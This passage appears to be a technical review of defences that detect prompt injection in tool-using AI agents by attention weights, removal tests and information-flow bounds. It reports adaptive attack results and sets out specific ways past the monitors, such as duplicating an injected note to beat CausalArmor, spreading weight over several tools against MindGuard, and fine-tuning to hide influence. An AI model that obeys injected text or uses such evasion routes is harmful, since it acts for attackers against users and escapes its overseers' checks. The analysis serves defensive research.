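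CausalArmor lowered performance on harmless tasks more noticeably with stronger models. Utility without attacks fell from 89% to 82% on Claude 4 Sonnet and from 93% to 87% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The results change when attackers can adapt. He et al. gave an automated attacker a description of each defence and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 50 cases against MELON, 18 against PromptArmor and four against AttriGuard, which used all three rewriting steps for this test. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no more successes against AttriGuard.

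All the successful attacks on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker could reduce the instruction to a hint that the site had more information, so visiting it looked like a reasonable part of the user's task. Rewriting the hint did not remove the agent's reason to follow it.

The comparison by He and colleagues did not include CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor against an attacker that read the conversation and changed a shop's product data in response. CausalArmor reduced the attack's success rate from 89% to 4%, but the attacker did not adapt to the removal scores.

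### Ignoring the labels of irrelevant documents

Removal can also limit label creep, the spread of security labels to nearly everything an agent writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes passing labels through a language model as an unsolved problem.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes keeping only the labels of documents that affect the output. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds the messages that influence the model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original but can carry fewer restrictions.

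Suppose an agent has read a trusted price list and an untrusted review, and the user asks for a price. If the review does not affect the answer, the model can answer again from the price list alone, and the new answer does not need the untrusted label. RTBAS also regenerates its output from selected passages, but it selects them using attention and gradients.

### When removing one passage changes nothing

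Removal tests can fail when two passages have the same effect. Suppose an attacker puts the injected note in both the invoice and an email. The agent makes the transfer with probability 0.90 when both copies are present, 0.88 when only one is, and 0.02 when neither is. Removing one copy lowers the probability by only 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.88.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total effect between the copies. It adds the passages in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. The first copy raises the probability by 0.86 and the second by 0.02, so each copy's value is

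(0.86 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.44

This problem could let an attack get past CausalArmor. Measured in log-probability, each copy has an effect of log(0.90 / 0.88) = 0.02. If removing the user's request lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, the request's effect would be 0.06, and CausalArmor would flag neither copy at its default margin. The effect of removing both copies together would be 3.8.

Kim and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to spread influence across many passages, because one passage usually contains the decisive instruction. This argument does not cover an attacker who includes two copies, since each contains the whole instruction. Kim and colleagues suggest Shapley-style tests as future work, but an exact calculation for n passages requires 2ⁿ inputs, or 1,024 for ten passages. Removing all the untrusted text at once would take less computation, but it would not show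 which passage was responsible. MELON and AttriGuard already treat all tool results together, so one copy does not hide the other's influence in the same way.

The opposite problem occurs when two passages work only in combination. If the transfer has a probability of 0.90 with both passages and 0.02 otherwise, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.88. The two effects add up to 1.76, twice the passages' actual combined effect. Each passage again has a Shapley value of 0.44, so Shapley values don't show whether the passages are two copies of an instruction or two parts of one.

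The agent's own reasoning can also act as a copy of the untrusted text. If the agent has already written that it must make the payment, deleting the invoice leaves that sentence in place. CausalArmor hides such reasoning only after flagging a passage, so the reasoning could prevent CausalArmor from flagging the invoice. AttriGuard also keeps the agent's earlier responses when it runs the model again.

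### Unnatural inputs and random variation

Deleting text can leave an input unlike anything the model normally sees, such as a tool call with no result or a conversation with no request. A change in the output may then be a reaction to the gap. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the user's request in MELON's second run, that run could make arbitrary tool calls, and the attack success rate against MELON was 2.7%, compared with 0.95% when they replaced the request with a neutral task.

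Deletion also removes useful facts. CausalArmor removes a whole tool result at a time, so the measured effect of removing an invoice combines the influence of its total with that of the injected note. Replacing only the note with harmless text would separate the two, but the defender would need to know where the note is.

Štorek and colleagues make small changes to the vectors that represent a passage, rather than deleting it, and measure how much the output probabilities shift. This keeps the input close to the original, but a small change can have a different effect from removing the passage.

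Tests that compare generated calls are affected by randomness, since a model may produce different calls from the same input. He and colleagues used settings meant to prevent this, but some runs still differed, which they attribute mainly to changes on the providers' side. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, AttriGuard reduced Llama 3.3 70B's utility without attacks by about 20%. These tasks can require up to 18 tool calls, and each call must pass its own test. If each harmless call had a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, all 18 would pass only about 70% of the time.

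Comparing probabilities, as CausalArmor does, avoids most of this variation because the model scores the same call each time. Repeating the test and averaging the results would also help, but would require more model runs.

### Fitting attention to removal effects

A removal test needs a new run for every passage or group of passages, while the attention weights come from the original run. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combine the two methods by using removal tests to learn which attention heads are informative. Their method, AT2, gives every head its own coefficient:

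score of a passage = sum over all heads of (coefficient × attention to the passage)

For each head, the method adds up the attention to all tokens in the passage and averages the result over the output tokens. It then multiplies each head's result by that head's coefficient and sums over the heads. Suppose one head has a coefficient of 2 and another has 0.1. The first gives 0.30 of its attention to the injected note and 0.02 to the invoice's total, while the second gives 0.05 and 0.60. The note scores 0.605 and the total scores 0.10. A plain average over the two heads would have ranked the total first.

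Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples, testing each with 32 random removals. Each removal hid about half of the tokens under study by preventing the model from attending to them. They adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original output. Training took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new output needs no removals.

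AT2 was tested on question answering, summaries and written reasoning, with three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. One measure was how much the output's log-probability fell when the five passages with AT2's highest scores were removed. The other was how accurately the scores ranked many random removals by their effect.

AT2 did better than average attention and gradients. It matched a method that runs many removal tests on every new example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Even when it had to recompute the attention weights, AT2 took less than half as long as one run of the model.

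Attention can therefore predict the effects of removing text well, but an equal average over heads is unreliable. The most useful layers in Phi-3.5-mini were mostly the middle ones, which MindGuard favours, but in the other two models the large coefficients were spread more evenly across layers. Always favouring the middle layers may therefore not suit every model.

AT2 predicts the effect of removing a group by adding the scores of its members, so it can't correctly predict both the effect of removing one copy of the injected note and the effect of removing both. If each copy had a score of 0.44 on the probability scale, the sum of 0.88 would be right for removing both, but 0.44 would be far too high for removing one. AT2 also has the other weaknesses of the removal tests it learns from.

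### Testing attention at the decision token

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results do not show how well attention predicts the effect of an injected note on an agent's choice of tool. Their tests used ordinary text with no attacks, and most outputs were full sentences, whereas the choice of tool may depend on a single token. Attention also behaves differently when a model copies a fact than when it decides what to do.

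A direct test would run an open model on AgentDojo, stop at each decision token, and record the probability of every available tool and several attention scores for each source, such as MindGuard's edge weights, Isotope's contested share and AT2's score. It would then replace one source at a time with harmless text of the same length, keep the rest of the history fixed, and measure the change in the log-probability of the chosen tool. The agent wouldn't need to generate new text, so each replacement would take one pass through the model. Having the agent choose its tool without writing any reasoning first would keep it from copying the injected instruction into the history.

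The test should also replace sources in pairs, to find duplicates and instructions split between documents. A decision with ten sources would take 57 passes: one for the original input, ten for single replacements, 45 for pairs and one with all the untrusted text replaced. A thousand such decisions would take 57,000 passes, fewer than Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to train AT2.

The sample should include injections that the agent obeyed, injections that it ignored, and harmless documents. The main result would be how well each attention score ranks the sources within a single decision by the effect of removing them. Comparing this with a ranking by passage length would show whether attention predicts that effect better than length does. Any learned coefficients should be fitted on AgentDojo environments that are not used in the test, and part of the test should use injections that an attacker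 has optimised to draw little attention.

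## What a high or low score shows about the model

A low score from Isotope or MindGuard does not guarantee that untrusted text had little influence on the agent's choice of tool. Isotope's documentation calls its score an upper bound on that influence, and in the MindGuard paper, Wang and colleagues offer a proof that any call passing their test is secure. But both define influence by the same attention measurements that produce the score, so neither claim holds for influence in the ordinary sense.

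### The upper-bound claim

An upper bound on influence is a number that the real influence can never exceed. Proving that a score is an upper bound requires a definition of influence that is separate from the score, such as the effect of removing the text, and an argument that the score is never smaller than that influence. Isotope has neither. A later section of its documentation limits the claim to "measured influence" under the propagation model recorded with each decision, which makes the bound the same as the measurement.

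Isotope's tests show why the restriction matters. On the same attacks, the average untrusted share was 0.045 under Isotope's rule and 0.000 under ordinary rollout. If every propagation model produced an upper bound, the lower figure would also be valid, which would mean that injections that clearly succeeded had almost no influence. The documentation's conclusion that rollout is wrong is reasonable, but it is based on how the attacks turned out. The documentation contains no proof that Isotope's rule can't fail in the same way on other inputs.

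Isotope also deletes weak attention links, so its score is not a true bound. In the developer's tests, keeping those links raised the average score of harmless decisions.

### MindGuard's Proposition 1

MindGuard's definition of security starts with a policy that divides the sources of a call into permitted and forbidden ones. A call is secure if the influence of every forbidden source stays within a predefined threshold, θ. Proposition 1 states that every call passing the Anomaly Influence Ratio test meets this definition. The proof, in an appendix, has three steps:

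1. The forbidden sources are all the tools that the agent did not call.
2. The influence of a forbidden tool is the larger of its two attention weights, one to the called tool's name and one to the arguments.
3. In a call that passes, each of these weights is less than τ times the combined weight of the user's query and the called tool. The influence is therefore less than the larger of the two products, which the proof calls θ.

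The algebra is correct, but step 2 defines influence as the same weights that the test has just limited. The proof would still hold if MindGuard filled its graph with random numbers. It shows that the measured weights are small relative to two other measured weights, but it doesn't show what caused the call.

The proof also doesn't meet the paper's own definition, which requires a predefined θ. With τ = 0.5, θ changes from 0.1 for a call where the query and the called tool have a combined weight of 0.2 to 0.4 for a call where they have 0.8. Although the proof doesn't argue this, a fixed limit exists if MindGuard's normalisation makes the weights for each target add up to 1. No uncalled tool could then pass with a weight above τ / (1 + τ), which is one-third when τ = 0.5.

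The limit applies to each tool separately, so an attacker could get around it by registering several tools. Five uncalled tools with a ratio of 0.4 each would all pass at τ = 0.5, although together they have twice the weight of the query and the called tool combined. The policy also does not cover documents, because the forbidden sources are all tools.

Wang and colleagues call the proposition a formal security guarantee, but that is inaccurate. As they write later in the paper, attention is not strictly causal and they provide no universal bounds.

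### Influence that a share leaves out

Untrusted text can change a decision by drawing attention away from the user's request, even if it adds almost no content of its own. Suppose a head at the decision token gives equal attention scores to the request and an attention sink, so softmax gives each a weight of 1/2. If an attacker adds a third token with the same score, each weight becomes 1/3, and the head passes on a third less of the request. Suppose also that the model's score for send_email is three times the request's weight, and its score for finish is fixed at 1.2. The send_email score then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the agent ends the task without sending the email.

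Isotope's rule multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector. This keeps the sink from dominating the score, but it also gives an attacker's token with a very short value vector a share close to zero, even if that token redistributes attention. Xu and colleagues include this kind of interference in their limit on small changes. Their formula for a single head has one term for the content a token sends and another for how it redistributes attention, and Isotope's rule has no counterpart to the second term. The example is artificial, since even the sink's value vectors in Isotope's model were not close to zero.

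A small share can also decide a close choice. The next table gives two invented numbers for each source's contribution at the decision token. One is how much the source raises the scores of both tools equally, and the other is how much it raises the score of transfer relative to send_email.

| Source | Raises both tools | Raises transfer over email | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 | 88% |
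| User's request | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Invoice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% |

Adding the invoice turns a 0.1 lead for send_email into a 0.1 lead for transfer. The invoice supplied only 2% of the total by size, but all of that contribution favoured transfer, while most of the rest made no difference to the choice. The contested share would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.17, below Isotope's threshold of 0.35, so the gate would allow the transfer.

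Suppose instead that the invoice contains a warning not to pay unknown accounts, and its contribution is −0.2. Then send_email leads by 0.3, but the contested share is still 0.17, because a share, like RTBAS's score, has no sign. A gate could therefore block a call because a document counted strongly against it, even though the model made the call on the user's instructions.

Isotope's rule also has no term for the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, so it treats whatever an MLP adds as having the same mix of sources as the vector that went in. But an MLP's output can change sharply when its input crosses a threshold. For example, a unit might output nothing for inputs up to 0.9 and ten times the excess above that. If trusted text supplies 0.88 and the injected note 0.04, the input is 0.92 and the output is 0.2. Isotope would attribute about 4% of that output to the note, although the output would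 be zero without it. The output would also be zero without the trusted text, so no division into shares would describe this case well.

The score can also overstate a passage's influence. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can give nearly all its attention to a passage without affecting the result, for example because another head with the same attention weights adds exactly the opposite vector. The share of attention therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on influence.

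### Heads that help detect injections

Even when attention to an injected instruction affects the model, it may help the model recognise the attack. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from a defence that changes attention instead of measuring it. The defence adds learned gates to each attention head. The program labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, and a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the head's attention to each type before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If a head gives equal attention to a trusted and an untrusted token, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the weights from 0.50 each to 0.91 and 0.09.

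Training adjusts only the gates (18,432 numbers for GPT-OSS-20B) and does not change the model's own weights. It uses pairs of responses and favours the one that follows the user over the one that follows an injected instruction.

Most of the trained gates shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted attention towards it. To find out what effect that minority had, Shilov and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, with only some of the gates switched on. The injected instructions were to send an email.

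| Gates switched on | Sent the attacker's email | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Those that increase attention to untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Increasing some heads' attention to untrusted text more than doubled the detection rate without making the model obey injections more often. A measure that averages over heads would have counted the extra attention as extra influence from the untrusted text. However, training had changed these heads' attention, so the result does not establish that the same heads detect injections in the original model. The model also obeyed less than 1% of the time in every condition, so it is hard to see how the two groups of gates affect obedience.

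Attention clearly affects obedience overall. The same study trained language models to rewrite injections until they worked. The most successful attacker reached a 97% success rate on InjecAgent against the ordinary GPT-OSS-20B and 10% against the gated version. An attacker with full access to the model could still break the gated version, but needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half the cases. Changing attention changed the model's behaviour, but the effect depended on which heads changed, which a single total for each source does not show.

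### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention explains a model's output predates tool-using agents. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and then combine the results with a single attention layer. On tasks such as classifying sentiment and answering questions, the attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effects of removing words. Jain and Wallace then froze each trained network and searched, for each input, for very different attention weights that would produce almost the same prediction. They often found such weights, and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the explanation for the prediction.

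Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. The networks could do this, but their attention differed less from the original than in the input-by-input search. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. Weights from the original networks helped this model more than weights from the imitators, which suggests that the original attention had captured something real about the task. On some datasets, fixed and equal attention worked about as well as learned attention, so attention could not have explained much there. They concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation.

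In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) penalised models during training for attending to certain words, such as gendered words in biographies used to predict a person's occupation. Attention to those words fell to almost nothing, with little loss of accuracy, even though the models still relied on them. Recurrent networks moved the information to neighbouring words. A simpler network gave the penalised words longer vectors to make up for their small weights. In a user study, the altered attention misled participants into thinking that a biased model did not use gender.

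Tracing attention through the layers and weighting it by the length of the value vectors are meant to detect these two workarounds. These corrections address some of the criticism of raw attention, but not the objections about direction, redistribution and feed-forward blocks.

The search by Jain and Wallace applies less directly to Qwen3-8B, because their networks had one attention layer, while Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. Wang and colleagues argue that total attention over many heads is harder to manipulate than attention in a single head. The weak correlation between attention and the effects of removing text doesn't always hold, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues predicted those effects well after learning how much weight to give each head.

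An attacker who can only write text can't impose the training penalty on attention that Pruthi and colleagues used. But a developer who fine-tunes an agent to keep its untrusted shares low could lower the score without reducing the untrusted text's influence.

### Noninterference and information flow in bits

Security researchers have definitions of influence that do not involve attention. The strictest is noninterference, which requires that changing the untrusted input never changes the trusted output. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so for an agent, noninterference requires that the probability of each tool call stay the same whatever text the invoice contains.

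A model that reads the invoice will almost never meet this requirement, and Štorek and colleagues consider it too strong a target for language-model agents. A system can meet it when the model that chooses the tool never receives the text, as in FIDES when the planner leaves a variable unopened.

Noninterference also covers texts that nobody has written yet, which a measurement from one run cannot do. Suppose a document has a field for whether a payment is approved, and a head attends to the field only when it contains "yes". A run with "no" in the field would have a score near zero, but the decision to pay would still depend on the field. Xu and colleagues constructed a head like this, with attention of about 0.000000002 for one value and almost 1 for the other, but found nothing so extreme in practice. Each of the 11,746 inputs that Qwen3-8B had used received at least 1% of the attention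 in 11 or more heads.

Quantitative information flow replaces the all-or-nothing requirement with a measure of how much information flows. The usual measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input. Suppose the invoice contains the injected note half the time, and an observer sees only whether the agent made the transfer.

| Chance of transfer without the note | Chance with the note | Mutual information |
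|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 bits |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 bits |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.69 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit |

Only the first row satisfies noninterference. A limit in bits can allow small amounts of influence, which may still be harmful. At 0.005 bits, the attacker gets paid once in every 100 attempts. A single bit is enough to control any yes-or-no decision, so the one-bit channel that Costa and colleagues propose protects the user only if both answers lead to acceptable actions. Attention shares can't be converted into bits, and a contested share of 0.586 does not limit how much an attacker can change the probability of a call.

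### What GIF proves

GIF, the method by Štorek and colleagues, measures information flow through a language model in bits. It considers random noise added to the embeddings of a passage, which are the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. The flow is the mutual information between this noise and the model's next token. Since the exact value is too hard to compute, GIF replaces the model with a simpler channel that responds in the same way to very small changes. The information through this channel has a formula:

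GIF = ½ × sum of log₂(1 + s × m) over all independent directions of change

Here s is the variance of the noise, and m measures how strongly a change in a given direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. With s = 0.01 and two directions with m = 50 and m = 2, the result is 0.31 bits, nearly all from the direction with m = 50.

The paper proves that the true flow is at most the GIF value plus an error that shrinks faster than s as s approaches zero. The proof assumes that the model is smooth near the prompt. This means that when the passage changes slightly and the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the vector the model uses to predict the next token changes almost in proportion, with an error no larger than a constant times the square of the change. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument, though the paper notes that this does not verify any deployed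 model.

Unlike Isotope's score, GIF is an upper bound on an independently defined quantity. But the bound covers only tiny changes around one prompt, not the removal of a passage. The proof also doesn't quantify the error at the noise level a developer uses in practice.

Like RTBAS's gradients, GIF is unreliable when the model gives one output a probability close to 1. In a choice between two tools, the effect of a small change in their scores is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen tool. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. An injection that raises the probability of the transfer to 99.9% can therefore get a very low GIF value. Xu and colleagues prove that GIF's signal fades in this way and can be close to zero for a text that decides the output. Attention weights do not have this weakness, because the model computes them before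 the final probabilities.

The Sightline paper tested GIF on ordinary program calls. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.65, depending on the model, or 0.63 to 0.75 when its values were summed over 32 output tokens. Sightline, the paper's own attention-based method, scored 0.91 to 0.96.

Štorek and colleagues report the opposite ranking. On three agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, GIF found nearly all the harmful flows and did better than attention-based methods such as RTBAS. A low threshold makes it easier to find nearly all of them but flags a lot of harmless text, so they also test GIF with a language model that reviews what it flags. Each group found its own method better, using its own labels and its own version of the other approach, so the comparison remains open.

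### Limiting how often a score misses

Xu and colleagues conclude that no amount of attention, high or low, can prove whether a text influenced the output. Their guarantee for Sightline limits how often it misses real influence. They collect labelled calls from many software projects and draw one real case of influence from each. They set the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of these cases score below it. With 999 projects and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new project comes from the same population, the chance of missing a real case drawn from it is at most 1%.

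This method works with any score, so a developer could set a threshold for Isotope's contested share in the same way. A threshold on a poor score would carry the same guarantee but clear very few of the texts that had no influence. At a limit of 1%, Sightline cleared 44% to 66% of them, AttnTrace 22% to 27%, and GIF, in its original form, less than 4%.

The assumption about new projects is a serious limitation for security, because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs. An average miss rate of 1% does not show how often the score would fail against an attacker who searches for the cases it misses. Xu and colleagues tested Sightline under attack on 120 tool-call turns from AgentDojo, with a limit of 5%. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 attack calls. However, the benchmark's attacks were not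 written to evade Sightline.

### Uses that the evidence supports

An attention score can rank the sources of a decision, so that an investigator knows where to look first. MindGuard identified the right tool in at least 95% of the attacks it detected. The score does not have to be a true percentage for the ranking to be correct, and errors that affect all sources equally do not change the order. GIF can also rank sources. In an example from Štorek and colleagues, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction telling an agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. An investigator could then confirm the result by removing the top-ranked passage and running the agent again.

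Scores can also be compared between decisions if the model, prompt format, source labels and settings stay the same. Otherwise, even the same call can get different scores. Isotope's documentation gives the attempted transfer in the invoice example a contested share of 0.586 in one place and 0.478 in another, without explaining the difference. Both values are above the threshold of 0.35, so the gate would withhold the call either way, but on Isotope's scale the invoice contributed more than the user at 0.586 and less at 0.478. On a new model, the attention sink's value vectors may be about as long as other tokens'. If so, the correction for the sink will not work and the contested share needs new tests.

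Isotope's certificates record the scores, so an auditor can find the decisions with the highest shares or see which past actions a stricter threshold would have stopped. To recompute a score, the auditor would also need the full input and the exact version of the model, neither of which appears in the sample certificate. Every certificate also has a field labeling the score an upper bound, but "measured share under these settings" would be more accurate.
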